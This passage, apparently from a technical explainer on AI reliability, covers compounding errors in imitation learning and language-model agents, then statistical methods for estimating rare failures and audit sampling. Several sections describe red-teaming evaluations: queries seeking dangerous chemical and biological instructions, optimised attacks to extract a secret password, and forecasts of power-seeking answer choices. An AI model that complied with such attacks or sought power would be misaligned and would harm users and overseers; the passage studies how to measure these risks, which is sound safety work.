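3. Adding up over all the steps, the expected cost is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The theorem's limit is εT², about twice as much, because it assumes only that the error rate averages ε over the run. All the error probability could fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability εT and ruin all T steps.

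The limit is much lower if recovery is possible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that if a mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total is at most uεT, or εT when u = 1. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, which cannot be measured from the demonstrations. The learner, as well as the expert, has to know how to recover.

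The table uses ε = 0.001. The "no recovery" column assumes the same error rate at every step.

| Steps | Expected cost with recovery (εT) | Expected cost with no recovery | Theorem's limit (εT²) | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,136 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The theorem's limit equals the largest possible cost at T = 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here, and exceeds it for longer runs, where the limit is no longer informative. If the learner never recovers from a mistake, its exposure is about 5% in a 100-step run and 37% in a 1,000-step run, but testing it on the expert's situations gives an error rate of 0.1% for both.

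A system that partly recovers from a mistake can still make many more. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The model is wrong 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous output, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items and 284 in 1,000.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects corrections in the situations the learner reaches:

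1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train a new model on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.

For the car, the second round of data would include the approach to the verge, with the expert's steering correction. In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time so that a weak model doesn't fill the data with situations that later versions will never reach. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

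With enough data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger produces at least one version whose extra cost is at most about uεT plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected. The guarantee helps little if mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T.

DAgger's main practical drawback is the amount of expert time it requires. Twenty rounds with a single 1,000-step run in each would require 20,000 expert judgements, and with so few runs per round, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the run length. The partly trained model also has to act and make mistakes during training. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program, so its judgements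 were easy to obtain.

### When the quadratic growth does not occur

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without any corrections from the expert. Their result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation needs three conditions:

- Training minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. This is the usual loss for language models.
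- The model uses the same parameters at every step, or at least shares them between steps.
- Some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the learner loses compared with the expert is then at most:

8R × log(2N/δ)/n

R is the maximum reward for a run, N is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run, T, does not appear directly in the limit, but if each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the limit grows in proportion to T.

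The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The model and the expert pass through the same situations until the model first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance of a departure during a run is the same whichever is in control. The loss is at most R times that chance. In the example with ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one mistake rises from about 10% in 100 steps to 63% in 1,000. Under the three conditions, the limit on this chance depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. If the chance stayed at 10% as runs grew from 100 to 1,000 steps, the largest expected loss would rise only tenfold, from 10 to 100.

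Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling rewards to keep R fixed. The learner's loss stayed the same or fell slightly as runs got longer.

Quadratic growth is still possible if the model learns a separate policy for each step, in which case DAgger can help, or if the expert's choices vary at random. The third condition may also fail, for example if a human driver checks a mirror that the car's cameras don't capture. Foster and colleagues think behaviour cloning is probably unstable in some practical cases and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why. An operator can check by measuring, at two or more run lengths, the share of runs that depart from the expert at any point. If that share rises steeply with length, the reassuring theorem doesn't apply to the system.

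### Language models that read their own mistakes

Language-model agents carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by running commands or operating a browser. Before each step, the model reads the text of the task so far (its context), including its own earlier answers. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input to later steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition relative to the model's previous total, so an earlier mistake did not make a later correct addition count as wrong.

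Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, which answered without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

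Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because the context was longer. This loss was smaller in larger models, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

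Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their training rewards right answers, or because they worked out each turn without looking back at earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do more steps in one turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, whereas large models that answered directly managed no more than six.

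Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent tests that are more realistic than adding numbers, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because they rest on judgements about why an agent failed.

### Multiplication and compounding

Long tasks can fail often even if no mistake makes another more likely. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that t steps all succeed is pᵗ. At 99% per step, a run has an even chance of being flawless after 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after 693. In true compounding, by contrast, a mistake raises the error rate of later steps.

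A falling success rate cannot show whether one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. If any mistake ruins the task, success depends only on whether a first mistake happens, so later mistakes don't affect the success rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that multiplying a constant per-step success rate gave the best-fitting curve for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, the accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Most of the models were small or old, but the results show that a curve based on a constant step error rate can fit well even when the actual rate is not constant.

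Differences between tasks can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making the risk of failure appear to decline during a task. METR, which tests AI agents, plots their success rate against the time people need for each task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explained these curves with a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the curves cannot establish a decline. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, each with its own constant risk, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy half, so the average risk appears to decline even though the risk within every task is constant.

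Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. If the risk rises during a task, the two-hour run succeeds less often than the pair of one-hour runs.

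METR's older data showed a rising risk for the five strongest models. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Neither dataset gave clear evidence of a declining risk for any model. Compounding errors may not explain the rise where it did appear, because a two-hour task could be harder per minute than a one-hour task.

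### Evidence from agents in 2026

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step human judgements of more than 2,400 agent runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents worked in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

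These jumps are large, but they have a smaller effect on the total number of mistakes. If those rates held over a 50-step run, a software agent would make about 2.4 mistakes, compared with 1.5 if its error rate stayed at 3.0%, and a computer-use agent would make about 5.5 instead of 2.7. The chance of a flawless run would be the same with or without the jump.

The jumps also don't prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with each step wrong 1% of the time, and one in ten is hard, with each step wrong half the time. Even if no step affects any other, a step will be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, because most wrong steps come from the hard runs. Rahman and colleagues pooled runs of different difficulty, so a good deal of the difference in their figures may come from this mix.

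Whether an agent recovers depends heavily on feedback. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which can reveal mistakes that the agent's own reasoning missed. In 84% of the failed runs they examined, the last step looked correct. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled without an error signal.

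In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. On the same set of desktop tasks, the share ranged from 46% to 66% among three models. These figures include corrected errors in tasks that later failed for another reason, so they are not comparable with the 72% and 19%.

The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next, the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell as the number of steps grew. In one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though it fell much less when the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool. Scores could decline this way even if one mistake didn't make the next more likely, because the chances of getting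 each step right multiply.

The evidence that self-conditioning has shrunk therefore comes mainly from the addition task, where reasoning removed it. Rahman and colleagues show that mistakes still cluster in realistic work, but they did not insert mistakes to see what followed. It is still unclear whether the strongest current agents are free of the effect.

### Inserting a mistake on purpose

The most direct way to detect compounding errors is to test the system on the same step with and without an earlier mistake. The operator stops a run and makes two copies, one with a correct history and one with a realistic mistake in it. The system continues from both, and the operator scores each next step by whether it was right for the situation in that copy. Repeating this early and late in many runs separates the possible causes.

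| Cause of failure in long runs | Late steps compared with early ones, correct history | Effect of the inserted mistake on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplication | Same error rate | None |
| Later steps are harder, or the context is too long | Higher error rate | None |
| Compounding | Same error rate | Higher error rate |

Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. If a mistake raises the next step's error rate from 3% to 40%, about 20 runs of each kind would usually reveal it. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 750 of each.

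A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small Qwen3 model number the records in a long list without reasoning. Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and added 1 correctly each time, so every later count was wrong even though the model made no new errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that such inherited errors were the largest category of long-task failure among data-analysis agents. Scoring only the final result would not distinguish inherited errors from compounding ones.

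The remedy for plain multiplication is to make each step more accurate, but an inherited error has to be corrected in the stored value. When Serval put the correct count before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. This works only if a person or program outside the model can supply the right value.

Deleting the history is less reliable. It helped in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, where only the latest total matters, but shortening the history made performance fall faster in Mittal's tests. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a command right after seeing it fail, mostly because they copy the command's text. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, presumably because it also removed the evidence that the command had failed.

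For a robot or a car, the equivalent experiment is to start it slightly off course, in a simulator or another safe setting, and measure how often it gets back and how much the detour worsens its performance. A system may fail this test even if it passes every test from a normal starting position.

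## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure can be too rare to appear in any practical test and still happen many times in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chatbot that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. This is a tail risk, a risk from events too rare to affect averages but severe or numerous enough to matter. An operator can put an upper bound on the rate of such failures, extrapolate from near misses, or test on cases where failures are more common and correct for the difference.

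### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes all n independent test cases, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small (all logarithms in this section are natural). The resulting bound of 3/n is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would contain a failure.

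A clean test of a million requests therefore gives an upper bound of three failures per million, which still allows 30,000 failures in ten billion requests. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in ten billion requests, the operator would have to test 30 billion requests, three times as many, without a failure. One failure in the test raises the bound only to about 4.7/n, so it does not make the test much weaker as evidence than a clean one.

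The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the system will receive. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test leaves out, all of those could fail, and the upper bound for ten billion requests rises from 30,000 failures to about 100 million. The test cases must also be independent. A million cases made of a thousand rewordings of each of a thousand questions may provide little more evidence than a thousand cases, if the system gets all the rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong. Finally, the checker must recognise every failure. If the checker overlooks half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

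### Right once or right every time

Most tests of language models run each question once and report the average score, so two models with the same score can behave very differently. Suppose both score 97%, but one always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If each question is run four times, the first model still gets 97% of the questions right every time, but the second does so on only 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The first model's failures are easy to find and avoid, while the second can fail on a question it answered correctly during testing.

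*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly on repeated tries. All five scored 100% on a measure that gives credit for at least one success, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

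Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and it probably makes them look more inconsistent than they would be on everyday questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Even four correct answers to a question are weak evidence that the system answers it reliably. By the same calculation, one correct answer is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on that question, and four correct answers with a rate of up to 53%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tries without a failure.

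### Forecasting from near misses

Repeated tries also reveal near misses. A request that leads to a harmful answer once in 500 tries will usually pass a single test, but it is more worrying than one that never produces such an answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a five-step method to forecast failures that the test did not produce, based on differences in how often requests fail.

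1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This usually means sampling many responses. If the behaviour is one specific text, the model's own probabilities give the answer directly.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
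4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

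For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, −log p shrinks by this same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| How rare the query is | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
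| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

The riskiest query in a test of 1,000 would fail about 1% of the time, but the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is about 13%. This forecast depends heavily on the few highest measurements. If the measured failure rate of the riskiest query in 1,000 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would have been 4%, and a measured rate of 2% would have raised it to 29%.

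The same line can be used to estimate the chance that at least one of the n queries gets a bad response, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.0003, it is 95%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that each query would produce a specific harmful sentence. For four Anthropic models, they then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

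Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Queries close to the worst therefore seem to predict the worst better than typical queries do.

But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000 (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a small error per query matters over billions of queries.

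In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers also sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up the model for a particular job and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05.

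Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test size, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have required running billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. The results therefore support a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 much better than one from 1,000 to ten billion, and they don't show what happens if users start asking for different things.

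### When a rare kind of input is missing

Schwarzer and Niekum object that common inputs may carry little information about rare ones. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 20,000 is of a special kind on which the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line still gives a failure probability of 0.13 for the riskiest query in 100,000. The true probability is at least 0.9, because about five of the 100,000 queries are of the special kind. No method that uses only the common queries can correct this error.

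This can happen even if the test is a fair random sample of real use. Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split real user prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger set representing deployment. From the test set, they forecast the highest probability that any prompt in the larger set would make a model begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

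They also worked out where such errors come from. For large enough samples, and for tails that are not too far from the assumed shape, the error in the highest score is approximately:

forecast − true highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

- The rank term is luck in the test sample. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but it may really be a one-in-500 or a one-in-5,000 score. This noise is the same for every model apart from its scale. With a line through ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average, which may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.
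- The curvature term appears if the true relation is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line towards the extreme, and too low if they rise faster.
- The occupancy term is the effect of a rare, risky kind of input that the test set happens to lack. It always makes the forecast too low.

A larger test reduces the chance that a given kind of prompt is missing, but the operator cannot determine the size of the occupancy term from the test scores. A missing kind of prompt and a curved tail can each make a forecast too low, so the result for toxic prompts alone does not show which was the cause.

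#### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model could also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies an adjustment only if it would lower the relevant risk score.

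The first experiment used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Attacks optimised against the model made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps, and the squared error fell by a factor of 14.

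These numbers are for squared errors, so the typical error fell by less, by a factor of about 8 in the password game and 4 on the grid. On the grid, ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecasts as much as the new method did, although the new method did better once the researchers calibrated both sets of forecasts. On the real toxic prompts, the researchers used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by a factor of about 1.8, and it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

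Training on a measurement can also make it less informative, as happened with the reward models described earlier. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterward.

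The method needs risk scores for large training sets that already include the rare kinds of input. It can therefore make forecasts from later small tests more reliable, but it does not protect against kinds of input that nobody thought to include. The largest model trained in this work had 8 billion parameters.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Then:

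failure rate in use = average over test cases of [P(x)/Q(x) if the system fails on x, and 0 otherwise]

Suppose a model fails only on requests that contain a certain word. One request in a million contains it, and the model fails on a fifth of those, so the true failure rate is 2 in ten million. An operator would need about 15 million ordinary requests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Instead, the operator draws 1,000 test requests, half of which contain the word. The word is then 500,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. About 100 requests fail, and the estimate is 100/500,000 divided by 1,000, or 2 in ten million.

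The estimate can be badly wrong if the test distribution neglects another way of failing. Suppose the model also fails on every request that contains a second word, which occurs in one real request in 100,000 but only one test request in a million. The true failure rate is then about 50 times the estimate. A test of 1,000 requests will almost always miss the second word, and nothing in its results will look wrong. About one test in a thousand will include it, and there the single failure counts as ten, so the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly a thousand times too high. The estimates are right on average, but almost all of them are too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that stable-looking weights are not proof that the test covered every path to the failure.

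#### Rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on three very small language models. Wu and Hilton gave the models random sequences of tokens and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. They checked the estimates against the true probabilities, which they found by running about 4 billion random inputs. These probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

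Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Both used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output, to find inputs that made the target token more likely. A second family of methods fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated it. These methods gave worse estimates, but the best of them clearly beat direct sampling.

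Importance sampling works only if the search finds some failing inputs. Wu and Hilton give a counterexample in which a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that can't feasibly be reversed. A search would never find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that input searches often find nothing for the rarest outputs, so the estimate is exactly zero. An operator should treat such a zero as a failed search, because it doesn't measure how rare the failure is.

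#### Rare responses to the same input

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a failure can also come from an unlikely response to an ordinary prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained to write children's stories would continue one fixed prompt with text that was very hard to read. The method repeatedly rewrites the end of a story, favours changes that make it harder to read, and corrects for this preference afterwards.

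The search measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling did, using about the same number of generated tokens (more than 400 million). Some of these estimates still changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the search, so they are probably reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable over and over, as in a character's name that ended in dozens of "ru"s, rather than telling a difficult story. The model gave some of these texts a high probability. Someone who had read only ordinary stories from the model would hardly have predicted this, which supports the objection that rare failures can differ in kind from common near misses.

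The method of Dorman and colleagues needs a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to the failure. Many failures have no such natural score, since an agent either deletes a database or does not. Yang and colleagues instead use any measurable signal that tends to accompany the failure, such as the probability of a delete command. They train a copy of the model to produce the signal more often, sample from the copy, and weight the results. In tests on two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, where certain tokens had to appear in the text, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. When they tried the method of Dorman and colleagues on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

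#### Models that show only their answers

An outside tester often cannot see a model's internal values or the probabilities of its words. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only prompts and responses. The method sends the model a set of prompts, keeps those that gave the most extreme responses, and varies these slightly to find more prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. After several rounds, it multiplies together the share of prompts kept in each round and the share of the last set that counts as a failure. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and 30% of the last set counts as a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

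Eshra and colleagues estimated how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write far too much, using as few as 200 responses per model. These estimates apply to artificial prompts made by turning random numbers into tokens. The researchers say the results are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Choosing a method

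An operator should start with the rule of three, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. If the bound of 3/n, multiplied by the expected number of requests, is a tolerable number of failures, the operator needs no other estimate. An operator who can accept 100 failures in ten billion requests would need 300 million clean tests. That may be possible for a program that checks its own results quickly, but not for a system whose answers doctors have to review.

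If the bound is too high, the operator may be able to extrapolate from the test results. Extrapolation suits cases where near misses can be measured on a scale, such as the share of 500 responses that go wrong, and where deployment is no more than about a thousand times larger than the test. The operator can first check the method by hiding most of the test data and using the rest to predict the highest hidden scores. This check would have exposed the errors on toxic prompts, but it cannot reveal a kind of input that is missing from all the data.

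Importance sampling is better for rarer failures if the operator can define the failure exactly, find examples of it, and calculate how much more common each case is in the test than in use. An adversarial search can find the examples but doesn't give their probabilities. The operator must also be able to trigger the failure safely, because the method causes it many times. Repeating the estimate with a different search helps, because a large difference between the two estimates means that at least one search missed something.

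When two methods disagree, the choice between them should depend partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Parulekar and Liu found that a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, and a less biased one usually did better when both mistakes were penalized about equally. For a failure that could kill someone, the operator should therefore plan around the higher estimate. If the operator has reason to think the test is missing a whole kind of request, they should not rely on any of these estimates until the test includes some requests of that kind.

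## Collecting evidence from the cases that normally go unobserved

The accuracy of a hidden-error estimate depends on the cases used to make it, so an operator eventually needs real outcomes from the unobserved region. Often the cheapest way to get them is an audit sample, in which people check randomly chosen cases that would otherwise go unchecked. If the system's decision prevents the outcome, the operator has to decide some cases differently to see what happens. If failures are too rare for either method to find, a program can search for them.

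### Audit samples

Suppose a photo-sharing site passes a million items automatically in a month. Staff check a random 2% of them, or 20,000, and find 10 that should not have passed. Each checked item represents 50, so the estimate is 10 × 50 = 500 bad items. Because the count is only 10, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 240 to 920. Checking 8% would take four times as much work and roughly halve the width of that interval.

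Staff can often get a better estimate from the same amount of work by checking suspicious items more often than others. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the uneven rates:

estimated number of bad items = sum of 1/q over the bad items found

Here q is the chance that staff would check that item. They find a bad item with probability q and count it as 1/q, so on average every bad item in the million adds 1 to the estimate.

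Suppose 400 of the 500 bad items are among the 100,000 that the model scored closest to its cut-off, and the other 100 are among the remaining 900,000. Staff check 10% of the items near the cut-off and 1% of the rest, which makes 19,000 checks. On average they find 40 bad items near the cut-off, each weighted as 10, and one elsewhere, weighted as 100. The estimate is again 500, but its typical error falls from about 157 to about 116. Without the weights, finding 41 bad items in 19,000 checks would give an estimate of about 2,160 in the million.

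If staff stopped checking the 900,000 items because they find so little there, the typical error would fall to 60 and the estimate would seem more precise, but it would be 400 instead of 500. No weight can correct this, because an item with q = 0 never enters the sum. Even if the 900,000 items contained 50,000 bad ones, the estimate would still be about 400.

Such gaps often arise by accident. An audit tool may not be able to show videos, or the clerks in the invoice example may set aside the Portuguese invoices they are randomly assigned. The operator can find these gaps by comparing the completed checks with the log of all cases for each kind of case.

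### PinSieve, an audited system in production

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens content for low quality at Pinterest. Simple models decide the easy items, and a small model scores the rest using both images and text. Items that score below a cut-off pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. Reviewers normally judge every item the model sends them, but an item that passes gets a label mainly if an audit selects it.

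The system stores how each label came about and, for audited items, the probability of the audit. This makes it possible to estimate the miss rate, which is the share of all low-quality items that pass:

miss rate = weighted bad items that passed / weighted bad items in total

In the earlier example, suppose reviewers also found 4,500 bad items among those the model had sent them, each with a weight of 1. The miss rate would be 500/5,000, or 10%. Someone who forgot the weights would get 10/4,510, or about 0.2%.

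Pinterest ran the new model alongside the old one for three weeks before putting it into service. The share of these harder items that passed automatically rose from 20.5% to 42.0%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly, to about 13%. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%, costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next.

The productivity and cost figures were measured directly, but the miss rate is estimated from the audit. Gao, Wu and colleagues do not give the audit rate or an interval for the miss rate, so the slight fall could be due to chance. They also cap extreme weights, which keeps a single rarely audited item from dominating the estimate but undercounts bad items in the regions that staff check least. With a cap of 50, for example, an item that should count as 100 counts as only 50.

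Audit labels can also improve retraining, provided the training data are not chosen solely on the basis of errors that people happened to see. In an offline test on six months of data, the researchers retrained the model each month on 50,000 stored examples and tested it on the following month. With the lowest-scoring half of the items passing automatically, the miss rate averaged 21.7% without retraining and 17.7% with retraining on a representative random sample. It fell to 13.3% when the selection added uncertain and recent cases, within limits on how far the mix could depart from normal traffic.

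In a separate test on the last month, a model retrained on its own observed errors missed 71.9% of the bad items. Passing half the items at random would miss only 50%, so this model was worse than chance. A likely reason is that most of the observed errors were harmless items the model had sent to reviewers, because reviewers see all of those but only a sample of the bad items that pass. Training on them would teach the model that suspicious-looking items are usually harmless.

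### Deliberate exploration

A lender can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, so it has to approve some applicants it would normally reject. It should choose them at random and record each one's chance of selection, so that it can apply the same weighting to the results.

Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants a month. It earns 100 when a borrower repays and loses 900 when a borrower does not, so it breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. Suppose also that 80% of the rejected applicants would repay, but the lender does not know this. The table shows how much different amounts of exploration would cost and how precisely they would measure the repayment rate.

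| Exploratory loans | Expected loss | Expected defaults | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10 | ±11 points |
| 200 | 20,000 | 40 | ±5.5 points |
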